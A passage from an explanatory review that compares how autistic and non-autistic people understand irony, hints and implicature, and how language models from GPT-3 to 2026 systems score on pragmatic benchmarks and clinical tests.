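Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos explain this difference by the skills each task requires. Linguistic-pragmatic tasks require vocabulary, grammar and an understanding of conversational norms, such as being informative enough. Social-pragmatic tasks also require theory of mind. An autistic person with good language should therefore do well on linguistic-pragmatic tasks but may have trouble with social-pragmatic ones.

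The researchers tested the idea on Spanish-speaking children aged 4 to 10. Twenty were autistic and 20 had developmental language disorder, a marked delay in vocabulary or grammar without autism. Two comparison groups of 20 had neither condition. One matched the autistic children in age, and the other was younger but matched them in grammar.

For linguistic pragmatics, the children judged statements by a cartoon cavegirl learning Spanish. She might say that some of the boxes had a toy in them when they all did, and the children were supposed to object. For social pragmatics, they heard six of the Strange Stories, which included a lie, a joke and an ironic remark, and explained why a character had said what they did.

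The autistic children did about as well with the cavegirl as the children with language disorder and the younger children. In the two clinical groups together, language ability explained 17% of the variance in these scores, and theory of mind did not contribute significantly. On the stories, the autistic children did worse than the children with language disorder and the younger children. Language ability explained 16% of the variance in the story scores, and theory of mind explained a further 20%.

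These results fit the distinction but do not establish it. Only one of the six stories was about irony. The children had to explain the stories aloud but only had to say "right" or "wrong" to the cavegirl, a difference that Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos acknowledge. The Strange Stories are also used as a theory of mind test, so some relation between the two scores was to be expected.

Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos classify the French request task as linguistic because "Can you" is a standard way of making a request. This explains only half of the task. It doesn't explain why participants also understood many "Is it possible to" sentences as requests, since French speakers mostly use that phrase for questions. Hints such as "It's cold in here" are a stricter test.

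### Using context without modelling the speaker

Mikhail Kissine, who also worked on the French study, offers a different explanation. Kissine (2016), in *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control*, distinguishes three strategies that a listener may use:

- An egocentric listener takes the interpretation that makes most sense from his or her own standpoint.
- An allocentric listener does the same but rules out interpretations that do not fit the speaker's perspective.
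- A Gricean listener works out what the speaker intends to communicate, which requires second-order theory of mind.

Understanding a hint often requires only the egocentric strategy. Suppose the window is open and somebody says, "It is cold in here." The listener understands that the speaker is cold and wants to be warmer, knows that closing a window warms a room, and closes it without considering what the speaker was trying to get done. The listener does have to notice and care that the speaker is cold, which involves thinking about another person's feelings, but this is much simpler than thinking about their intentions.

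Shortcuts like this don't work for irony. If someone says "This is the best movie I ever saw" about a film she hated, nothing in the situation makes the literal meaning of her sentence useful. The listener has to recognize that she disliked the film and that she assumes this is obvious to both of them. Some implicatures require similar inferences. In Grice's example, a letter recommending a candidate for a philosophy post praises only his English and his attendance. A reader works out what the letter implies by asking why the writer, who knows what the post requires, left out everything else.

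Kissine proposed that autistic people use the egocentric strategy and that non-autistic children under about seven use the allocentric one. Unlike Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos's account, his predicts that autistic people will understand a hint, even without conventional wording, if the situation alone makes clear what to do. It also predicts that they will have trouble when the right interpretation depends on what the speaker knows.

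### Experiments on hints

*Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts* (Kissine, Cano-Chervel et al., 2015) tested 15 autistic children aged 7 to 12 and 20 non-autistic children of about three. While each child was dressing a Mr. Potato Head, a toy with attachable parts, the experimenter at the table remarked, "Oh! He has no hat!" as a hint to add one. Later, a second experimenter at another desk said the same sentence about a picture in her magazine. The first experimenter then walked over, looked at the picture and repeated the sentence in agreement.

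All 15 autistic children responded to the hint by putting the item on the toy, compared with 13 of the younger children. Most of the autistic children also left the hats alone when the sentence was a comment on the picture, so they were not just reacting to the word "hat". This counts against the view that autistic people understand only requests with a conventional form.

The comparison with three-year-olds reveals little, because the autistic children were much older and had larger vocabularies. Doing nothing is also an ambiguous response, since a child who ignored everything at the other desk would have scored full marks for understanding the comments. Kissine and colleagues answer that such a child would still have recognised which remarks belonged to the game. Recognising this does require using context, but not thinking about what either adult believed.

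Marocchini, Di Paola and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism*, gave children of the same age the same test. An experimenter copied a drawing of a farm that only the child could see, and asked for the colours in three ways, four times each. The average numbers of correct answers out of four were:

| Group | "What colour is the grass?" | "I don't remember the colour of the grass" | "The colour of the grass is hard to remember" |
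|---|---|---|---|
| 14 autistic children, 9–12 years | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.14 |
| 28 non-autistic children, 9–12 years | 4.00 | 3.36 | 2.93 |
| 19 non-autistic children, 5–6 years | 3.32 | 3.58 | 3.26 |

The autistic children understood both kinds of hint about as well as the non-autistic children, despite scoring lower on theory of mind than those of their own age. Better theory of mind went with better hint scores only among the older non-autistic children, and only for the least direct hints. Marocchini and colleagues suggest that autistic children may have reached the answer another way, by responding to the word "colour". That could explain why they did well on hints, but not why they did better on "I don't remember the colour" than on the plain question, which contains the same word. The details of the pattern may not be reliable, because the groups were small and the theory of mind effect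 only just reached significance (*p* = 0.03).

In both of these experiments, a child could succeed without considering what the speaker knew. Trott and Bergen's stories require the reader to consider it. In one, for example, the reader knows that the car's heater is broken, but the passenger who says "I'm cold" may not. A reader who considered only their own knowledge would never take the remark as a request to turn the heater on.

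In *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention*, Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024) gave slightly adapted versions of these stories to 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic university students. When the speaker did not know about the problem, autistic students chose the request paraphrase 86.5% of the time and non-autistic students 82.7%. When the speaker did know, the figures fell to 14.4% and 10.6%. Scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits did not predict the answers either.

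Kissine's claim that autistic people use only the egocentric strategy appears to be wrong for these students. His wider account could still be right, because the allocentric strategy is enough for this task. The reader must track what the passenger knows, but not what the passenger thinks the driver believes.

Frost and colleagues found that one measure, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, predicted how students read the hints. In this test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the emotion or mental state. Across both groups, students with higher scores matched their answers more closely to what the speaker knew. Scores on false-belief stories predicted nothing, but 46 of the 52 students had perfect scores, which left little variation to predict from. Researchers disagree about what the eyes test measures, and some think it reflects vocabulary or emotion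 recognition more than theory of mind.

Frost and colleagues conclude that the division into linguistic and social pragmatics is too simple, because hints require thinking about the speaker and yet the autistic students understood them. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos expect trouble with social pragmatics in people whose theory of mind is weak. These autistic students did as well as the others on the eyes test and nearly as well on the false-belief stories, so the theory would predict that they understand hints. All 26 were also at university, and 14 had diagnosed themselves, so the result may not hold for autistic adults in general.

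Frost and colleagues suggest that irony is harder because the speaker's belief is often the opposite of what she says, and because the listener usually has to read her tone and face. The French results support the first reason better than the second. Knowing the speaker's preferences beforehand helped both groups, but an ironic tone or expression did not improve accuracy in either. The autistic participants also looked at the speaker's eyes and mouth as much as the others did.

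None of these researchers tested the same autistic people on both ironic remarks and hints that depend on what the speaker knows. The students who understood "I'm cold" so well might have understood George too. For now, the best-supported explanation is that people can understand most requests from the situation, with at most some attention to what the speaker knows, while irony also requires them to work out what the speaker expects them to see.

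### Recognising irony and understanding it

Some studies have found no difficulty with irony. In a 2011 experiment by Chevallier and colleagues, Glenn says that he came by plane instead of by train, and Ben answers, "How clever of you!" Participants chose whether Ben admired the decision or thought Glenn silly because the plane takes longer. When Ben's tone was clearly ironic, autistic participants chose the ironic explanation as reliably as non-autistic participants. In another 2011 study, by Pexman and colleagues, children picked up a "nice" duck or a "nasty" shark to show how a puppet had meant a remark. Autistic children did as well as non-autistic children.

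Deliens and colleagues think such tests overestimate how well autistic people understand irony. When every ironic remark has a marked tone or plainly conflicts with the facts, a participant can learn to choose the non-literal option whenever something does not match. In the shark test, one puppet said "That was a great play" after the other had kicked the ball and missed the net. A participant could choose the shark just by noticing this mismatch, without working out what the speaker thought of the player or why she put it that way.

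Kissine also distinguishes two ways of misunderstanding irony. A listener may miss it altogether, or may realise that the speaker is being ironic without working out what she means. A test that offers a choice between an ironic and a literal option detects only the first kind of failure. The test format affects non-autistic adults too. In earlier work by Deliens and colleagues, they could tell ironic tones of voice and facial expressions from sincere ones when asked to choose, but in an act-out task the same cues were a less reliable guide to what a speaker wanted.

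The act-out task only partly solves the problem. George had two objects in front of him, so a participant who noticed that his answer clashed with his known tastes could click on the other object without understanding the irony. Deliens and colleagues accept that autistic participants may have done this, which would explain why they did better when they knew his preferences. If so, their score of about 50% may overstate how often they understood him.

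The paraphrases in the heater stories have a similar weakness. The literal option was "I'm really cold; it's too bad the heater is broken", which a passenger who did not know the heater was broken could not mean. Students could therefore have chosen the request by elimination. They would still have had to consider what the passenger knew, so the result is still evidence against a purely egocentric strategy, but it does not prove that they recognised a request. Frost and colleagues suggest removing the mention of the heater and letting people select every paraphrase that applies.

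Asking people to explain a remark in their own words prevents such shortcuts, but it also tests their ability to explain. Marocchini and colleagues describe a study in which autistic children understood hints such as "That cake looks delicious" but had more trouble than other children explaining why the speaker had not asked directly. A test based only on their explanations would have underestimated how well they understood the hints.

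Tests also need items where the literal reading is correct. In a 1996 study by Ozonoff and Miller, autistic adults sometimes took "Can you…?" as a request even when the story called for a literal question, such as "Can you water the lawn?" in a conversation about a water shortage. On a test made up only of requests, taking every such question as a request would have raised their scores.

### Impairment or difference

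All the experiments so far compare autistic people with a non-autistic standard, and some researchers think this is a mistake. Marocchini (2023), in *Impairment or difference*, argues that the word "impairment" misdescribes what may be a mismatch between two kinds of communicator. She was first author on the study with the farm drawing and has since identified herself as autistic.

Marocchini's main alternative is the "double empathy problem", which Damian Milton proposed in 2012. On this view, autistic and non-autistic people find each other hard to understand, but researchers have blamed only autistic people for the difficulty. She cites experiments in which non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions and inferring mental states in autistic people than in other non-autistic people. In a small study by Williams and colleagues, conversation flowed better and rapport was greater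 when two autistic people spoke to each other.

She also objects that researchers report a deficit when autistic people do badly on a test, but often say that they "compensated" by some other route when they do well. One brain-imaging study of sarcasm attributed lower activity in autistic participants to a deficit and higher activity to compensation, so no result could have counted in their favour. Non-autistic people also use general knowledge and deliberate reasoning to understand others, but nobody calls that compensation. The same criticism applies to the suggestion that autistic children answered hints by reacting to the word "colour", unless somebody shows that other children don't do this. Marocchini and colleagues in fact suggested the same strategy for the five- and six-year-olds.

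In a 2021 commentary that Marocchini quotes, Kissine takes the opposing view, describing the whole autism spectrum as "robustly characterized by lifelong disabilities in intersubjective communication". Deliens and colleagues take a milder position. They reject the stereotype of the over-literal autistic person, but warn that good results with requests should not hide how much difficulty autistic people have in everyday social life. However the irony task results are labelled, a participant who misread George would have handed him the wrong ball.

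The double empathy problem does not by itself explain why the same autistic people had trouble with irony but not with requests. It might if irony depended more than requests do on assumptions that speaker and listener share. Researchers could test this by having autistic and non-autistic listeners interpret ironic remarks by autistic and by non-autistic speakers. If the difficulty comes from a mismatch between speaker and listener, each group should do better with speakers from its own group. If it comes from irony itself, autistic listeners should have about as much trouble with autistic speakers as with non-autistic ones. None of the experiments on requests and irony described here compared speakers in this way.

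## How well do language models understand irony, implicature and indirect requests?

Researchers have tested language models with the kind of story they give to people, in which somebody makes a remark and the reader chooses what the speaker meant. A few of these are clinical tests, but most come from researchers who study models or adults in general. By 2026, the best models tested made few mistakes about irony and indirect requests in short written stories. Models still did worse than people on implicature in natural conversation, although part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured it.

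### The first comparisons

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested language models and 374 people on multiple-choice questions covering seven phenomena: polite deceit, indirect speech, irony, breaches of Grice's maxims, metaphor, humour, and coherence (whether two sentences make a sensible story). It included models up to the GPT-3.5 family, so the model scores are now out of date.

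In one indirect speech item, Nate's wife sees him getting ready to leave, gestures towards the full garbage bag and says, "Are you going out?" The correct answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out, and the literal option is that she wants to know his plans. The two distractors, that she wants him to bring friends over or to spend more time with the family, appeal to a reader who relies on loose associations.

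The smallest models performed at about chance, and the largest came close to human accuracy on some phenomena. When people were wrong, they usually chose the literal option and rarely a distractor. The strongest model, text-davinci-002 from 2022, showed the same pattern but chose the literal option more often than people did. Hu and colleagues concluded that the larger models could interpret the sentences literally, so a lack of literal competence was unlikely to explain their mistakes. This pattern resembles the single dissociation that clinicians look for, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because literal options tend to repeat words from the remark, and a model could choose them for that reason alone.

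Models did worst on irony, humour and conversational maxims. In the humour task, which asked for the best punchline to a joke, text-davinci-002 chose the same one as people only 55% of the time. Hu and colleagues pointed out that in all three, a speaker does something the listener does not expect.

Hu and colleagues also removed the stories and kept only the remark and the question. Irony scores then fell the most in both people and models, while scores on indirect speech fell much less. Many of the indirect remarks, such as "I am getting cold", apparently suggest a request even without a story. A high score on these items is therefore weaker evidence of intent inference than a high score on irony. In another version, they shuffled the words of each story, and the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. Those models may have been reacting to individual words more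 than to the situation.

In *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with a much larger set of 14 tasks. Models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation trailed people, and their scores varied more from task to task than people's did. In one task, the second speaker always began with "yes" and then used a figure of speech that showed either real agreement or sarcasm, so a model could not succeed by treating every answer as sarcastic.

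### Telling models about Grice

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tried to raise scores with instructions alone. They used the same set of items but left out humour and coherence. Six models answered immediately, or after reasoning step by step, or after reading a short summary of Grice's theory and reasoning in line with it. Their accuracy on irony was:

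| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Summary of Grice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 66% | 73% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 44% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 51% | 70% |

The summary helped every model with irony and brought GPT-4o, released in 2024, to about human level. GPT-4o's score also rose from 76% to 89% on maxims, but only from 93% to 95% on indirect speech, where it had little room to improve. A summary of relevance theory, a later account of how listeners choose an interpretation, helped GPT-4o about as much.

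If a paragraph of instructions can remove a model's deficit, the model must already have had some of the ability. GPT-4o could evidently work out most of the irony but often failed when it had to answer immediately. About three quarters of its gain came from step-by-step reasoning, without any theory. However, Phi-4 and the larger Qwen model got worse at irony when they reasoned step by step and improved only with the theory.

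The instructions may also have revealed part of the answer. The summary includes an instruction to look for a mismatch between the literal meaning and the maxims, and the literal option is always wrong in these items. In one item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The wrong answers are that he enjoys the fighting, that the air conditioning is welcome, and that he has remembered his wife's birthday. The last two are implausible, so a model that merely avoided literal readings would do very well. Control items with sincere remarks would expose this strategy, but the irony task has none.

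Sato and colleagues tested whether any impressive-sounding theory would improve GPT-4o's performance. Telling the model to reason in line with graph theory or a theory of syntax gave lower overall scores than plain step-by-step reasoning. They also invented a "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", which holds that a remark made within 50 centimetres of the listener is always a command. When they gave GPT-4o only the name of this theory, it scored 90.0% overall, almost the same as when they gave it only Grice's name (90.2%). The name of a pragmatic theory, real or not, may help mainly by signalling that the speaker means something other than what they literally say. The full summary of Grice's theory raised the score to 94.0%, so its content probably helped too.

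Given these results, a model's irony score is hard to interpret without the prompt. GPT-4o's weakness could be corrected, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better intent inference.

### Written stories and sitcom dialogue

The most detailed results for 2026 models come from Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, a test in English and Mandarin Chinese with 943 items in each language. Its items come from three sources:

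- 165 short stories from the set that Hu and colleagues used, with Chinese versions that replace names, idioms and cultural references where a direct translation would not work.
- 718 questions with an indirect reply that means yes or no, such as "I'm more of a night owl" in answer to "Are you a morning person?"
- 60 longer scenes from a sitcom, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, on humour, irony and maxims.

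Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash did best. On the short stories, it scored at least 90% on every phenomenon in both English and Chinese. It scored 97% on irony in English and 96% in Chinese, and 97% on indirect speech in English and 100% in Chinese. It also scored 100% on humour in both languages and 98% on maxims in English, so on these stories it doesn't show the weaknesses that models had in 2022.

All eight models found the sitcom scenes harder. Cao and colleagues gave these to ten native speakers of each language as well, and the table compares them with three of the models:

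| Sitcom scenes | Native speakers | Gemini-3.5-Flash (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Llama-3.3-70B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, English | 85% | 95% | 85% | 48% |
| Irony, Chinese | 90% | 95% | 78% | 35% |
| Maxims, English | 79% | 87% | 65% | 47% |
| Maxims, Chinese | 91% | 90% | 88% | 23% |
| Humour, English | 66% | 78% | 62% | 27% |
| Humour, Chinese | 67% | 85% | 78% | 10% |

Gemini scored higher than the native speakers on five of the six sets and one point lower on the other. Each set has only 20 scenes, so a single scene is worth five points and small differences mean little. DeepSeek's results are more mixed, and Llama scored far below the native speakers on all six. Even models released within two years of each other differ too much for a general claim that "language models" do or do not understand irony to be useful.

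Gemini may have memorised some of the test material. The English stories have been public for several years, and transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are available online. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes but kept the dialogue, and in the humour task the right answer is the original punchline. The Chinese stories provide a partial check because they were newly adapted, so Gemini could not have memorised their exact wording. It averaged 95% on them and 97% on the English originals, so memory of the wording is unlikely to explain most of its success with the stories.

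Gemini did equally well in English and Chinese, but some other models did not. The four models that Cao and colleagues class as English-origin (Gemini and three Llama models) averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four Chinese-origin models averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. The Llama models were trained mostly on English text, which may explain why they did worse in Chinese.

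The models' wrong answers again tended to be literal. On the English sitcom irony, 54% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 45% of people's. On the Chinese irony, the figures were 76% and 15%. These differences mostly reflect the weaker models' errors, since Gemini made only 24 of the 726 errors on the English scenes and 18 of the 751 on the Chinese ones. The 15% represents only three answers, because the native speakers made so few errors on the Chinese irony.

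*CEI* (2026) seems to contradict this picture of irony, but its results are weak evidence of what the models understood because people hardly agreed on the answers. The seven models it tested did worse on sarcasm and irony than on any other kind of remark, with an average accuracy of 15.2%. People agreed most on sarcasm and irony, but even there their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

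The ceiling scores on indirect speech also call for some caution. Not all the items are requests; in one, a boy who has tripped a friend says "Everybody's being wild" to suggest that it was not his fault. A written story also draws attention to the relevant facts, since a full garbage bag would hardly appear in it for no reason. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) presents a test in English and Korean that puts such cues in a picture instead, so the model has to identify them itself.

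### Implicature in natural conversation

Gemini's lowest English score apart from the sitcom humour was on the indirect yes-or-no replies. It got 86% of them right in English and 89% in Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. Cao and colleagues did not test people on these. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, compared people and models on four kinds of implicature:

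| Kind of implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar ("some", so not all) | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Unstated causal links in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Replies in short invented exchanges | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Remarks in recorded telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect scalar score is not evidence of intent inference, because two of the models got every scalar item right without seeing what the speaker had said. When asked only whether a belief such as "Not all places nail them for tax" was true, they said yes, which is a reasonable guess for most statements of this kind.

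The telephone conversations seem to show the clearest remaining weakness. Apart from Llama, the models in the main comparison scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have tended to answer "false". This may be because they were scored differently from people. People rated how likely each implied belief was on a seven-point scale, and a rating above their own average counted as recognising the implicature. Models had to say whether the belief was true or false. For example, one speaker remarks that they live close to the golf course, and the implied belief is that they play golf near home. A careful reader might find this quite likely but still not call it true. The models may be missing what speakers convey in natural talk, but this comparison probably exaggerates how much they miss.

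Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models become less confident in an implied belief when the speaker cancels the implicature, as Barb does when she adds that she might leave work early. To pass, a model had to have accepted the belief first. On the telephone conversations, people passed 72% of the time and the best model, Qwen3 32B Thinking, passed 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 changed its belief correctly in 32% of cases, both when the next remark weakened the belief and when it strengthened it. The figure for strengthening is partly an artefact, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers, and if all ten were already "true", no further remark could raise it.

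Models also do worse when there are no words to interpret. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026), two small models scored 96% and 100% on indirect replies in words, but only 37% and 41% when the reply was just a gesture. Larger models may do better.

### Reading too much into a question

In most of these tests, the most tempting wrong answer is the literal one, so the mistakes they detect are literal ones. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) instead keeps the question the same and changes the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" is a hint when a timid guest says it to a host beside an open, draughty window, but in other situations it could be an offer to turn on the heater or advice to put on a jacket. Each of the five answer choices fits the question in some situation, so a reader cannot succeed just by rejecting the literal one.

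On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88%. Three models from 2025 scored lower, with OpenAI's o3 at 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65% and GPT-5 at 62%. This gap overstates the difference on ordinary items, since Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and people disagreed on them. GPT-4o scored 62% on the hard items but 82% on the full set.

When models made mistakes, they often chose an interpretation that was stronger or more hostile than the situation justified. In one item, a younger child is struggling with heavy groceries and an older sibling confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean that the younger child clearly couldn't manage. In another, a parent looks sheepish while asking for the volume to be turned down. People interpreted this as a request, while a model interpreted it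 as an apology.

These models had no trouble recognising that speakers might mean more than they literally say, but misjudged how much more. A prompt that encourages a model to look beyond the literal meaning could make this mistake worse, and the irony items Sato and colleagues used could not reveal it.

### Does reasoning first help?

Reasoning before answering helps some models with some tasks, but the best results do not depend on it. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised built-in reasoning in the models that have it, including Gemini-3.5-Flash, so Gemini reached its near-perfect irony scores with little or no reasoning. They then tested two prompts, one asking each model to reason step by step before answering and the other asking it to consider what the speaker thought and intended. Gemini did no better with either prompt, and its average in English fell from 93.5% to 91.8% with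 the second.

Weaker models gained more. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 67% to 71% in English and from 54% to 61% in Chinese when prompted to consider the speaker's mind. Averaged over all eight models and both languages, this prompt raised scores on the sitcom scenes by 4.6 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped most on the yes-or-no replies, where scores rose by 4.5 points, but it slightly lowered the overall scores of the two smaller Qwen models.

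Prompting models to think about the speaker also changed the kinds of mistakes they made. On the English short stories, the share of errors that were literal readings fell from 79% to 73%, while the share that were other misinterpretations rose. With step-by-step reasoning, the literal share was 80%. A prompt can thus lead a model to reject the literal reading without leading it to the right one.

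Models with built-in reasoning have only a small advantage in the other studies. On Arai and Ren's hard items, o3 did best, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 beat its ordinary model V3 by two points, which is within the margin of error. Asking the larger models to explain themselves before answering made almost no difference. In the implicature study, GPT-5.4 Thinking did best on the invented exchanges, but a model without built-in reasoning did best on the telephone conversations.

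### When speakers know different things

In all these tests, the model reads about other people's conversations, but in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), models talk to each other in a simulated building game. Three directors each see one side of a block structure, and a builder, who sees none of the sides, has to build it from their instructions within 20 turns. Everyone sees the board. To understand an instruction, the builder has to allow for the director's different view.

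VanderHoeven and colleagues connect success in this game to Grice's maxims. An instruction is fully usable only if everything it says is true of the director's own view and at least part of it is new to the board. The builder must also be able to recover exactly what the director needs to convey. They measure this by dividing the number of correct facts in the message by the number of facts that are either in the message or still missing from the board. If a director can see four missing facts and states three of them, the score is 3/4. Padding or a second possible reading lowers the score further.

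The models made little progress. When GPT-5.4-mini played the directors and GPT-4.1-mini the builder, the completed share of the structure rose by an average of only 7.9 percentage points from its starting level. Telling the builder to consider how well each message followed Grice's maxims raised this gain to 8.4 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the same instruction raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points, a borderline significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.05). Both figures come from games where the builder could use a tool to test moves in advance. Without the tool, the instruction did not help.

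Unequal knowledge explains only part of the difficulty. When GPT-5.4-mini models could all see every side of the structure, they advanced by only 16.1 points. A single builder with all the views finished with 93% of the structure in place, but it also had a helper program that suggested moves based on the correct design. The game therefore tests spatial description and planning as well as intent inference. There are no scores for people playing the same simulation.

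"Flouting" a maxim here means breaking it by accident, not breaking it openly to convey something, as an ironic speaker does. False messages did the most damage, followed by irrelevant ones, such as instructions about a wall that was already complete. Long messages caused GPT-4.1-mini to make more mistakes as a builder but had no clear effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Messages containing two instructions, which left the builder to choose between them, had almost no effect on either model. The most damaging errors thus came from the directors. A builder can often work out which of two things a director means, but it can't work out the colour of a block that the director has described wrongly by inferring intent.

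## How did language models score on tests used with clinical groups?

Clinicians use short written tests to check whether someone understands what speakers mean. In 2023 and early 2024, several research groups gave such tests to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which then ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the scores do not show what a model of late 2026 can do. They matter here because clinicians have given the same tests to people with schizophrenia, brain injury or autism.

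The results also conflict. GPT-4 failed a sarcasm test in one study but outscored people on irony in another. On a test of hints, it scored about 67% in one study and close to 100% in another.

### The APACS

In *THE PRAGMATIC PROFILE OF CHATGPT* (2023), Barattieri Di San Pietro, Frau and colleagues gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT the APACS, the same test that the seven clinical groups in Frau and colleagues' later analysis took. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) lists the six APACS tasks. In one, participants answer questions about their own lives, and in another they describe ten everyday pictures. The other four cover stories, humour and figurative language, which has one task with multiple-choice questions and one with open questions.

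ChatGPT's results were mostly like people's, but it had trouble giving the right amount of information (Grice's maxim of Quantity), drawing inferences from a text, and understanding humour and metaphors about physical traits. Barattieri Di San Pietro and colleagues suggest that a model can learn part of pragmatic competence from patterns in language, at least the part that current tests measure. They think it does less well when meaning depends on the situation or on what somebody else is thinking. Humour may fit that account, but physical metaphors fit it badly because they depend more on knowing what things are like than on anybody's beliefs.

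Two of the tasks also suit a chatbot poorly, because ChatGPT has no personal life to describe and GPT-3.5 could not see pictures. The comprehension tasks therefore allow a fairer comparison with patients than the production tasks do.

### Metaphor and sarcasm

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, Yakura (2023) gave six models the Metaphor and Sarcasm Scenario Test. Adachi and colleagues developed the test to distinguish children with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis now part of autism, from children who behave similarly for other reasons, such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. It has five questions about metaphors and five about sarcasm, each with five possible answers, including "Don't know".

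In one sarcasm question, an old lady walks into an old man's overgrown garden and says, "oh, what a beautiful garden it is!" The child chooses whether she thinks the garden is tidy, lovely, messy or spacious. None of the models chose "messy", and both GPT models chose "lovely", the literal reading. The full scores were:

| | Metaphor (out of 5) | Sarcasm (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0 12B | 1 | 1 |
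| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 |
| 199 children aged 8–10 without intellectual disability | 4.1 | 3.3 |

In an earlier study by Adachi and colleagues, 66 children diagnosed with Asperger syndrome averaged 1.8 on sarcasm, higher than any model's score. Larger models scored higher on metaphor, but not on sarcasm.

Yakura used only five questions of each type and reports one set of answers per model, with no statistical tests. If GPT-4 were equally good at metaphor and sarcasm, a gap as large as four correct answers to one would still arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The combined results for the six models are more convincing. The models answered 15 of 30 metaphor questions correctly but only 5 of 30 sarcasm questions, about what random guessing would produce. Bad luck also doesn't explain GPT-4's sarcasm score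 very well, because a model with the average child's success rate would get one or none of the five right only about 5% of the time.

Yakura concluded that models would need a distinct kind of training to understand sarcasm, partly because researchers have linked sarcasm in humans to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional learning. Whatever had changed in training by 2026, Gemini-3.5-Flash then understood nearly all the irony in the written stories that Cao and colleagues used.

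### Five tests in one study

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, in October and November of that year. Each model took five tests, 15 times each, in a new chat every time. The human comparison group was 250 adults recruited online, about 50 per test.

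The five tests were a false-belief test, an irony test, a faux pas test, the Hinting Task and the Strange Stories. In the irony test, participants read a short story that ends in a remark and say whether the speaker believed it. In the Hinting Task, which clinicians often use with people with schizophrenia, participants explain what a speaker meant by a hint at the end of a short everyday exchange.

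The models compared with people as follows:

| Test | Stories | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 7 | same | same | same |
| Irony | 12 | better | worse | worse |
| Faux pas | 15 | worse | worse | better |
| Hinting Task | 16 | better | same | worse |
| Strange Stories | 12 | better | same | worse |

"Same" means Strachan and colleagues found no significant difference or, for false belief, that models and people both scored close to the maximum. GPT-4's advantage over people was moderate on irony and hints (*r* = 0.32 for both) and large on the Strange Stories (*r* = 0.60). Its disadvantage on faux pas was also large (*r* = 0.55).

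Each story in the irony test had an ironic version and a sincere version, which served as a control, and each chat included some of both. GPT-3.5 made no mistakes on the sincere remarks but missed some of the ironic ones, mostly early in the chat. Llama 2 mistook sincere remarks for ironic ones and ironic remarks for sincere ones. GPT-4 could not have done so well by always answering that the speaker didn't believe the remark. The Hinting Task has no such controls because every story ends in a hint.

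Four of the five tests were already public, so the models might have learned the answers. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the published ones. This is good evidence against memorisation on the Hinting Task and the Strange Stories, where the answers are open-ended. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is weaker for false belief and faux pas, because those stories follow a fixed pattern that a model could exploit without understanding them.

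Other researchers had found that GPT models fail false-belief tests when the story changes slightly, for example when the object is in a transparent container, so that the character who was away can see it. Strachan and colleagues found the same, but they also gave the changed stories to 757 people, who failed half of the variants too. Failing these variants therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks something people have.

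The 15 chats with GPT-4 show how consistently it answers these stories, but they are not equivalent to testing 15 people. They also add no new stories, so a model that happens to do well on the 12 irony stories will do well on them in all 15 chats.

### Why GPT-4 did badly on faux pas

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Participants answer four questions. The important one is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no.

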